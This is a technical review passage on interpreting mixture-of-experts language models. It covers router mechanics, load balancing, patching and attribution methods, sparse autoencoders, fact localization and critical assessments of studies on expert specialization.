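| Model | Parameters | Attention | Context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Up to 1.5B | Softmax over the whole prompt in every layer | 1,024 |
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | Softmax over the whole prompt in every layer | 2,048 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B to 27B | Whole-prompt layers alternating with 4,096-token windows | 8,192 |
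| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | Softmax over the whole prompt in every layer | About 128,000 |

Public toolkits have reinforced the choice, since few researchers train their own sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters and selected layers of the 27-billion version. *Llama Scope* (He and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B with 256 autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 is closer to current designs because its larger versions accept images and only one layer in six attends to the whole prompt, but it is still a dense model without recurrent layers.

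Researchers have studied newer designs, mostly in models of modest size. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, examined the routers of five MoE models, including gpt-oss-20b and Trinity-Mini. *Who Asks, Who Answers* covers hybrids from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families, up to a Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. The largest exception is DeepSeek-R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire, an interpretability company, described and released sparse autoencoders for it in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025).

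The Qwen3.5 family may be the most useful link between studied models and leading open ones, because its models, at several sizes, repeat a group of three recurrent layers followed by one softmax layer. The 9-billion-parameter version has ordinary feed-forward layers, while the 35-billion-parameter version has 256 experts in each feed-forward layer. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the 35-billion-parameter version and points out that each group of four layers allows a comparison between recurrent and softmax layers at nearly the same depth. That version has the same kinds of parts as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a leading open model, and differs mostly in scale, with roughly a tenth of the total parameters and a sixth of the active ones.

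The 9-billion and 35-billion models also differ in width and depth, so the comparison between them is not well controlled. Better controlled models are feasible. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares three hybrids on knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense. Each has 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The hybrids share a training recipe and have the same softmax layers in the same positions. They differ only in the type of recurrent layer, apart from a small adjustment to keep the parameter counts equal. The same design would suit a study of mechanisms if researchers trained each version with several seeds.

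### Where the documented gap lies

DeepSeek-V4-Pro differs from Llama-3.1-8B in nearly everything that the standard methods assume. It has 200 times as many parameters in total, but uses only six times as many to process each token. Its attention does not keep a separate record of each distant token, its feed-forward layers do not apply the same function to every token, and its residual stream is four times as wide as the layers that read it. Both models are open, and all of these differences are documented.

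No comparable list of architectural differences exists between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 or Claude. The one feature known for Gemini is a similarity, since Google's models use sparse experts, as the leading open models do. The differences between the models that researchers have mostly studied and frontier models, including open ones, are therefore better documented than the differences between open and proprietary frontier models. They may not be larger, because public documents don't show how much open and proprietary frontier models differ.

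Benchmark performance is only indirect evidence about proprietary architectures. In its own evaluations, DeepSeek found V4-Pro's reasoning roughly three to six months behind the best proprietary models, and found V4.1-Flash level with them on standard agent benchmarks but weaker on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. *K2-Horizon* reports a similar pattern, with its model ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra on one tool-use benchmark but clearly behind in expert-level science. If proprietary developers had a radically better architecture, one might expect a wider and more uniform lead, though training data, computing budgets and reinforcement learning also affect these scores. The results make a large hidden advantage from architecture somewhat less likely, but provide almost no evidence about whether open and proprietary models share the same mechanisms.

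The missing information matters more for some claims than for others. Findings about how experts divide up their work in an open MoE model are a reasonable starting point for Gemini, but applying them to GPT-5 or Claude is a guess. Claims about how a model finds a fact in a long prompt are harder to transfer to any of the three companies' models, because they depend on the attention layout, which none of the companies discloses and which differs among open models. A finding from Qwen3.5 could fail in DeepSeek-V4, and nobody outside the companies knows which of the two, if either, a given proprietary model resembles. A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by stating which kinds of attention and recurrent layers its model uses and in what proportion, without revealing parameter counts or training methods.

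## How expert routing works and which analysis methods it disturbs

An MoE layer breaks the assumption that every token passes through the same feed-forward function. It keeps the residual stream, and the attention layers can stay the same too. Some analysis methods therefore work on MoE models unchanged, while others give wrong results unless researchers adapt them.

### One token's path through the experts

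Suppose a layer has $E$ experts, $f_1$ to $f_E$. The router is a matrix $P$ with one row per expert, and it turns the token's activation vector $h$ into one score, or logit, per expert:

$$g = Ph$$

Each $g_i$ is the dot product of $h$ with row $i$, so the router gives higher scores to experts whose rows point in roughly the same direction as $h$. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, build a small model that scores experts only by the angle between $h$ and their rows.

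The layer keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, turns their logits into weights and adds up their outputs. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, give the standard form, to which some models add a shared expert:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{g_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i\, f_i(h) + f_{\text{shared}}(h)$$

Some models apply the softmax to all $E$ logits and then rescale the selected weights to sum to one, which gives the same result.

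Take four experts with logits 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and −1.0, and let $k = 2$. Experts 1 and 2 win. Since $e^{2.0} = 7.39$ and $e^{1.8} = 6.05$, their weights are $7.39/13.44 = 0.55$ and $6.05/13.44 = 0.45$. Now suppose a patch changes $h$ a little, so that expert 2's logit falls by 0.06 and expert 3's rises by 0.06:

| Expert | Logit before | Weight before | Logit after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
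| 1 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 1.74 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

The activation has barely changed, but the layer now uses different parameters. At the point where experts 2 and 3 tie, the output jumps by $0.44\,(f_3(h) - f_2(h))$, no matter how small the step across that point is. The jump is harmless if the two experts compute nearly the same thing for this token, but otherwise it can be larger than the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

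### Load balancing

Left to themselves, routers tend to collapse in training and send most tokens to a few experts. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, compare four remedies. The oldest adds an auxiliary term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} q_i\, \bar{p}_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of routing assignments that go to expert $i$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts, the value is 1 when use is perfectly even and 2 when every token goes to the same two experts with equal probability, so training pushes the router toward even use.

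DeepSeek's alternative needs no auxiliary loss. Each expert has a bias, which training raises when the expert gets too few tokens and lowers when it gets too many. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and their weights still come from the original scores. In the example, a bias of 0.15 would raise expert 3 to 1.85 and put it ahead of expert 2, although expert 3's logit is lower. A researcher who looked only at $Ph$ would name expert 2 instead of expert 3.

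Across 98 configurations of a small MoE model, Falke and colleagues found that the amount of text the balancing covered mattered, while the choice of balancing method mattered little. If training requires even use of the experts within a single document, closely related tokens have to go to different experts, and the experts specialize less. Two models with identical architectures can therefore divide work among their experts quite differently because of this training setting.

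### Patching with the routing fixed or free

Activation patching in a mixture-of-experts model involves a choice that doesn't exist in a dense model. After overwriting an activation, the researcher can let the later routers select experts again or force them to keep their original selections. Free routing measures the full effect of the patch, including any change in which experts are used. Fixed routing isolates the effect that passes through the original experts, but it may produce a computation that the model would never carry out.

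In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) held the routing fixed when they patched individual experts. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the model's preference for "Virginia" over a false answer, "Milan". Adding noise to the subject's embeddings weakened this preference. They then restored the clean output of a whole expert layer at the last position and, separately, the contribution of one expert. They defined that contribution as the part of the layer's output that is lost when the expert's term is removed from the sum and not replaced.

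In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than the average for other active experts. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts per layer, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but restoring the best candidate expert raised it by 0.10, less than restoring other active experts. Restoring the pair of experts the router had chosen raised it by 0.30 more than restoring random pairs.

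A successful patch of the whole layer therefore doesn't imply that one expert is responsible. The contrast between the two models can't be attributed to expert count, since they also differ in training data and tokenizer. Even in Qwen3, patching expert 69 never made the true answer the model's first choice.

Researchers can also intervene on routing. Athmaram and colleagues added a constant to chosen experts' logits, so that a token took the path that other tokens usually take. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they moved the colon in a Python type annotation onto the path of the colon in clock times. The share of digits in the generated text rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. They argue that the effect must come from the choice of experts, because each expert receives the same input as before. That holds only at the first steered layer, because the swaps change the input to every later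 layer. A large constant also raises the chosen expert's weight from its normal 0.42 to about 0.96.

### Gradients across a discrete choice

Running a separate patch for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. This method multiplies the change in an activation by the derivative of the answer with respect to that activation. In the four-expert example, the derivative depends on $f_1$ and $f_2$ but not on $f_3$, because a small enough change leaves expert 3 switched off.

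Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, show why taking more derivatives doesn't solve this. Let $F(t)$ be the answer score as an activation slides from its original value at $t = 0$ to its patched value at $t = 1$, and let $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots$ be the points where one expert replaces another. Then

$$F(1) - F(0) = \int_0^1 F'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[F(\tau_j^+) - F(\tau_j^-)\big]$$

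Sampling derivatives at more points gives a better estimate of the integral, but the sum of the jumps stays outside it.

They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B by replacing active experts in two or three layers at once and measuring the change in the logit difference between two answers. Their baseline used first and second derivatives at five points along the path. They then repeated the edits while forcing the other layers to keep their original experts.

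| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the effect, routing free | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average error of the estimate, routing free | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Average size of the effect, later experts fixed | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average error of the estimate, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

With free routing, the estimate was off by about half the size of the effect in Qwen3.6 and by nearly a third in Gemma 4. With the experts in later layers fixed, it was almost exact, even though the effects were nearly as large. Using twenty sample points instead of five hardly helped. At least one later layer changed its experts in 92% of the edits to Qwen3.6 and 84% of those to Gemma 4.

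These edits replace whole experts, so they probably cause more swaps than a patch to one attention head would, and the errors may be smaller for patches that change less. Xu and colleagues add a correction that predicts the swaps from the recorded outputs of unselected experts. On a broader set of edits, it reduced the error by 60% to 63% in Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% in Gemma 4. But the correction currently takes more computation than running the edited model, so a researcher with a short list of candidates is better off running the patches.

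### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs and probes trained on the residual stream need no change, because an MoE model still has one vector per token after each layer. But replacing an activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, or pushing it along a feature to steer the model, may change the router's logits enough that a different expert runs. The feature's apparent effect could then be partly due to the change of expert. Athmaram and colleagues mention a steering method that avoids this by allowing only changes $\delta$ with $P\delta = 0$, which leave every router logit in that layer unchanged. A router with 128 rows rules out at most 128 of the stream's several thousand dimensions, so most remain available for steering. These changes can still alter the routing in later layers.

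Another option is to build the routing into the dictionary. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) gives each expert its own small dictionary and uses it only when the model's router selects that expert. For each token, the method uses 32 features from the 4,096 available, out of 65,536 stored in total. The dictionaries describe what the experts compute and don't replace an SAE on the residual stream.

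Circuit work on dense models often uses transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Researchers connect the active features across layers into an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. In an MoE model, the layer a transcoder must imitate computes a different function for each combination of experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, avoid this problem by building the graph from the model's own neurons. They justify this with evidence from 13 public transcoders for dense models, in which features that nearly duplicate a single neuron make up a large share of the active features in late layers, often about half.

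Neurons may even be a better unit of analysis in MoE models than in dense ones, because MoE models have so many more of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neuron that best detected each of a set of two-word phrases, then checked whether that neuron really responded to the phrase. Almost none did in a dense Gemma model, compared with 20% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. For transcoder features in the dense model, the figure was 76%.

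Their attribution graphs for that MoE model cover 23 short prompts. Within a layer, influence was very uneven across experts. On a scale where 0 means equal influence and 1 means one expert has all of it, unevenness averaged 0.92, compared with 0.62 if each token's eight selected experts had shared its influence equally. But in most layers the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts together, and in the last five layers pruning removed every routed neuron from the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the work preliminary and suspect the way the graphs assign influence may be partly to blame.

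An attribution graph also describes a single run, with the experts active in that run. It can show what an expert contributed, but not why the router chose that expert, unless the graph also traces the router's inputs.

### Locating a fact

MoE models complicate the search for neurons that hold a particular fact. If a layer sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts and uses all the experts equally often, each neuron runs on only one token in 16 on average, so its average activation over a dataset mostly reflects how often the router picks its expert. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adapted a neuron-scoring method from dense models but covered only models with about seven billion parameters. Two later studies seem to disagree about whether sparsity makes facts easier or harder to locate.

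Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, look for whole experts instead of neurons. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages, and the models often answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For each question, the method keeps the experts that carry significantly more weight when the answer is right. To avoid experts with a general role, it leaves out the first and last layers, drops experts that rank among the most heavily used on many questions, and subtracts each expert's average weight in the language of the prompt.

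This left about 20 of GLM's 5,760 experts per question, and about 17 of Qwen3's 6,144. To test them, Bandarkar and colleagues lowered their logits to the minimum, so that the router put other experts in their place, and asked the question again. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
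| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row is the important control. Intervening on the experts found for one question did little damage to the answer to another, so the method isn't just finding experts that answer questions in general.

The method needs wrong answers to compare with, though, so it can't examine facts that a model knows in every language, and it worked much less well on questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The results may therefore apply mainly to fragile knowledge. About 4% of previously wrong answers also became right when experts were turned off, roughly twice the normal variation between runs. Bandarkar and colleagues read this as a sign that the models have several routes to the same fact. Boosting the chosen experts in languages where the model had failed did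 not help, so these experts seem to be necessary but not sufficient.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared an MoE model, OLMoE-1B-7B, with the dense OLMo-7B over the course of training. They scored each neuron by how much its output raises the log-probability of the right answer $a$:

$$I = \log p(a \mid x + w\,m\,v) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $m$ is the neuron's activation, $v$ is the direction it writes to, and $w$ is the weight of its expert. Like direct logit attribution, the score leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers, including those on later routers.

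They then switched off the highest-scoring parts and tested the models on 906 examples from 12 relations, such as countries and their capitals. A model passed if the right answer was among its ten most likely tokens. The table gives the drop in that score:

| Parts switched off | OLMoE (MoE) | OLMo (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.1% | 16.5% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
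| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sparsity spreads knowledge out, but they also found that OLMoE's most important neurons were easier to identify during training. On average, the top 1% of its neurons received 49% of all gains in importance, compared with 26% in the dense model, and the neurons in that top group changed much less between checkpoints.

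Differences other than sparsity may explain the difference in damage. OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics, and has half as many layers. The attention layers in both models are dense, so expert routing could explain the results for heads only indirectly. The neuron comparison is also uneven, because switching off a neuron in OLMoE has no effect on a question if the router never selects that neuron's expert.

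The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bandarkar and colleagues show that a few experts can matter for one fact and hardly at all for others, but they also conclude that knowledge in MoE models is dispersed and redundant. They didn't test a dense model, so their results can't show that sparsity makes facts easier to find. Wang and colleagues did test one, but they removed parts that matter across many facts and measured how well the model still performed, which is weak evidence about how hard a single fact is to locate. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a dense model and an MoE model on the same data, search both for the same facts, and switch off an equal share of the parameters that are active on each question.

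## What experts specialize in

Each expert in an MoE layer processes only some of the tokens, and those tokens may have something in common. If every expert had a specialty that a person could name, researchers could interpret an MoE model one expert at a time, which would be much easier than interpreting a dense feed-forward layer. Researchers have proposed that experts specialize in domains such as law or mathematics, in languages, in particular tokens, in senses of a word, or in narrow tasks such as closing brackets. Experts may also divide up the tokens in a way that matches no human category.

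Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things:

| Measure | What researchers record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Routing frequency or weight | How often the router selects the expert, or how much weight the expert receives | A selected expert may add almost nothing |
| Output size | The length of the vector the expert adds to the residual stream | A long vector may have little effect on the answer |
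| Removal | How the output changes when the router can't use the expert | Other experts may compensate, or the damage may be general |

### Tokens, domains and languages

Early studies counted routing decisions and mostly found that experts specialize by token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) found no obvious pattern by topic in Mixtral, but the router often sent the same token, such as "self" in Python code, to the same expert. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result. *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the finding as no coherent pattern by topic, language or task, but some specialization in items such as special characters and auxiliary verbs.

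Models with more, smaller experts gave different results. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced this design to make experts more specialized, and *OLMoE* (2024) found that text from different domains activates markedly different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the earlier results came from how the models were trained. They think Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of one dense model's feed-forward layers, and that OpenMoE wasn't trained for long enough.

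The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) charts how much of the work each expert does on encyclopedia text, code and mathematics, relative to an even share. The charts cover two smaller models with about 16 billion parameters each. Experts' workloads differ more across domains in the model balanced with DeepSeek's bias method than in the one balanced with an auxiliary loss. DeepSeek's researchers have also measured specialization by removing experts. They argue that a model with more specialized experts should lose more performance without its top experts, because the remaining ones can't replace them.

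The Qwen team traced much of this difference to how much text the balancing covers. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that when training forces the model to use experts evenly within each small batch, it uses them in the same way whatever the topic, while balancing over the global batch lets domain differences develop. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives this as the reason Qwen3 uses global-batch balancing.

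Specialization by language also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the average weight each expert receives on Hebrew and English tokens, and counts a relative difference above 0.1 as a preference. In a Qwen base model, 56.2% of experts exceeded this threshold, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The threshold is low, so many of these experts probably handle both languages. The study also appears to average scores for experts with the same number across layers, although expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. This pulls the scores toward zero, so preferences within single layers may be stronger than these figures suggest.

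### Why similar tokens reach the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation that doesn't depend on any of these categories. The router is a matrix $P$ that multiplies the token's activation $h$, so for two tokens $i$ and $j$ the difference in their logits is

$$g_i - g_j = P(h_i - h_j), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \|g_i - g_j\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

Here $\|P\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar activations must get similar logits, and they get the same experts unless the choice was close. If the lowest selected logit exceeds the highest unselected one by $m$, the selection can't change as long as every logit changes by less than $m/2$.

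This simple bound is too loose to be much use, because it allows for differences in directions where real activations hardly vary. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the few directions in which the activations vary most. Splitting the difference into the part inside those directions and the part outside gives a tighter bound:

$$\|g_i - g_j\| \le \|P\,\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I - \Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

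The last term is small when most of the variation lies inside the chosen directions. At the middle layer of five MoE models, pairs of tokens with similar activations got similar logits. Pairs with very different activations sometimes did too, because many directions don't affect the logits. These measurements support the claim that similar activations are sufficient for similar expert use, but not the claim in the paper's abstract that they are also necessary.

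The argument explains some of the conflict between token-level and domain-level findings. An activation mostly reflects its token in early layers, but attention has mixed in the context by later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and ran both through gpt-oss-20b. The word went to largely the same experts in the first layer and to increasingly different ones in later layers. Studies of early and late layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

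It also suggests why balancing over small batches removes specialization. Each activation in a batch can be written as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the part all the tokens share. If $P\mu$ favors certain experts, it favors them for every token, and the balancing loss penalizes this. Training therefore pushes $P\mu$ to add the same amount to every expert's score, which leaves the experts' ranking and weights unchanged. In a batch of only biology text, $\mu$ would include whatever marks the text as biology, so the router would learn to ignore it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick see signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, and none in Trinity-Mini, which wasn't. The two models also used different optimizers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

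They conclude that specialization comes from the model's representations and not from the routing architecture. That goes further than the algebra, which doesn't determine which directions $P$ responds to. Training sets those directions, and so determines which differences between tokens affect routing. The algebra does imply that a feature in the residual stream can influence routing directly. A feature with direction $d$ and strength $f$ adds $f\,Pd$ to the logits of every token that has it. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) gives examples from crosscoders. In OLMoE, 91% of the tokens that activate a feature for formal technical language go to one expert. In Mixtral, 96% of the tokens that activate a feature for grammar and punctuation go to one expert. These are selected examples, but they show that an expert can respond consistently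 to a learned feature even in Mixtral, where researchers found little specialization by topic.

### Word senses in DeepSeek-R1

Olson and colleagues tested whether routing depends on meaning when the word stays the same. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences from a public dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, used in either the same sense or two different senses. For each sentence, they asked the model to define the word in context and supplied the opening of its reasoning, ending with that word. They then counted how many experts the two runs shared at each layer.

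Raw counts would be misleading, because DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 experts per layer and the two Mixtral models use 2 of 8. Two random draws of $k$ experts from $N$ share $k^2/N$ on average, which is 0.25 for R1 and 0.5 for Mixtral. The study therefore uses

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. If R1 shares six of its eight experts, the score is $5.75/7.75 = 0.74$. If Mixtral shares one of its two, it is $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$.

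In all three models, two uses of a word shared fewer experts when their senses differed, and the difference was statistically significant in each ($t$ = 12.1 for R1, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral-8x7B). The gap was widest in the middle layers and grew with model size, though the three models also differ in training. The number of experts can't explain all of this growth, since both Mixtral models have eight. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of R1's architecture from those of its training.

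Topic could be a simpler explanation, because sentences that use "bank" in two senses usually differ in topic too, and the activation at "bank" carries information about both sense and topic. To isolate word sense, researchers would need pairs of sentences with different senses but equally similar topics.

In the same study, Olson and colleagues looked for experts that specialize in reasoning strategies. They recorded R1's reasoning over 100 steps of one task in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations entering the router at layer 7. One feature was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", and the router sent these tokens to overlapping sets of experts. The researchers took this as evidence that experts specialize by thought process.

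This SAE is a weak basis for that claim. It was trained on 200,000 tokens, compared with 500 million for the Llama dictionaries described earlier, and its 30,000 steps of 4,096 examples amount to about 600 passes over the same data. The lists of experts are also not very distinctive. Expert 15 is among the top five for every listed token of the features found through "hypothesis", "approach", "consider", "so" and "UUID". It looks more like a generalist, since these features range from scientific hypotheses to identification numbers. Some overlap in experts is also close to automatic, because the SAE takes the same input as the router, and tokens that share a feature therefore share part of what determines their router logits. Olson and colleagues didn't switch any of these experts off.

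### Are expert neurons cleaner than dense ones?

Herbst and colleagues studied the neurons inside experts rather than routing. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The team compared six dense and six MoE models on 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX, programming code and surface properties of text such as capital letters. For each concept, they trained $k$-sparse probes, the classifiers that see only the $k$ most informative neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

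Probes on MoE experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while probes on dense layers needed more. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts per token, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%, and Mixtral did better than its dense counterparts. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total but uses seven times as many per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

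The comparison gives MoE models several advantages, though. For each concept and each $k$, the researchers trained a probe on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of an MoE model, then reported the best result. They began with 5,000 tokens per concept but kept only those that the router had sent to the expert in question, and tested on a quarter of what remained. The published set-up implies the following numbers, if the router spreads tokens evenly:

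| Model | Experts used per layer | Candidates for the best probe | Average test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | n/a | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | About 310 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | About 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | About 80 |

The highest of 6,144 noisy scores will exceed the highest of 32 less noisy scores even if the underlying neurons are equally good. In these three MoE models, the number of candidates also rises as routing gets sparser, so the larger number of candidates could produce some of the reported trend.

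The router's filtering may matter even more, because the original samples contain equal numbers of positive and negative tokens but the tokens sent to one expert may not. If a share $p$ of them are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.67 for a balanced sample and 0.97 when 95% are positive. An expert that received almost nothing but digits would therefore score very well on "contains a digit" because of the router's selection, even if none of the expert's neurons responded to digits. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they describe neither rebalancing the tokens nor correcting for the larger search.

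A fairer comparison would treat the dense model the same way. Researchers could sort its tokens into 64 groups by the similarity of their activations, treat each group as the input to an imaginary expert, and report the result for the best group. If the dense model then matched the mixture-of-experts model, the latter's apparent advantage would come from the test rather than the architecture.

Other evidence is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski's search for phrase neurons, described above, also favored an MoE model over a dense one, and they did check whether the neurons responded to their phrases. But Ternovtsii and Bilak built small models in which each expert is a single neuron and each layer makes at most 12 selections from 1,024 experts per token. Judging by the ten words each expert promotes most, they classed only about 15% as clear specialists and 65% as moderately polysemantic. Very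 sparse routing therefore doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, although their models have fewer than 85 million parameters and larger ones may behave differently.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts in words. For token $x$ and expert $E_i$ with routing weight $w_i(x)$, they measured the size of the expert's weighted output, $w_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$, because an expert can receive a high routing weight and still contribute little. They gave a language model the 20 text snippets where this value peaked highest, along with the words the expert promoted there. A second model then had to distinguish new snippets that activated the expert strongly from snippets that activated other experts.

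Most expert labels in the tested layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3 had an F1 above 0.8, and they describe quite narrow jobs. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another continues chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and a Qwen3 expert responds to Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues call these "task experts" and argue that a domain such as LaTeX may limit where an expert works without describing what it does.

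The labels describe what an expert does where it scores highest. The researchers drew their snippets from two million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert would process 250,000. They kept only the 40 highest-scoring snippets per expert and tested the label on the same kind of peak. An expert that closes brackets at its peaks could do something else, or very little, on most other tokens. In one of the failures, the label was too narrow. The labeling model described a Qwen3 expert as handling philosophical, legal or logical propositions, but the expert responded to explanations on any subject.

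To connect labels with outputs, they generated new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. Each sentence contained a word that should activate the expert, and they paired each sentence with a word the expert should promote, which didn't have to appear in it. On most of these sentences, the expert was among the eight largest direct contributors in its layer to the paired word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out about 80% of the time. These results support the labels on sentences designed to fit them, but don't show how much of an expert's activity on ordinary text the labels cover.

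They also use a numerical measure to argue that experts specialize in tasks rather than domains. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. In late layers, the departure was much larger with fine clusters than with coarse ones. Dividing a cluster can only preserve or increase a difference of this kind, so only the size of the gap is informative.

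### Experts that work on everything

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains and recorded the router's weights in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They define a layer's "standing committee" as the experts that rank among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains and best combine high rank with stable rank. Each layer's committee had one to five experts and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. The sets of top experts overlapped by about 87% on average across domains.

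The 70.5% figure mostly reflects how the study chose the committee. It comes from a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with four committee members, where the router selects six experts per token. If those four were always selected and all six selected experts had equal weight, the four would receive 67% of the weight.

By default, the researchers also read the router only at the last token of the prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, whatever the subject, and the activation at that token may reflect the coming answer letter more than biology or law. High overlap there is weak evidence of how the model routed the biology terms earlier in the question.

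Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages and again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the members often differ between their two lists. Of the 14 layers they report for web text, eight share one committee member with the exam committee for the same layer and six share none. That is more overlap than chance would produce among 64 experts, so some generalists do seem to exist, but an expert can be stable across exam subjects and not across kinds of text.

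The study's examples are consistent with both generalist and specialist experts. Words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to committee members, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many other experts. Averaging over a whole domain gives great weight to common words, so it favors finding generalists. Herbst and colleagues looked for unusual peaks, which favors finding specialists.

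### Prompts and generated text

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether expert use follows the content of a problem. They took solutions that 60 models wrote to 30 competition mathematics questions and examined how three MoE models route that text. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. They then compared pairs of solutions by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one.

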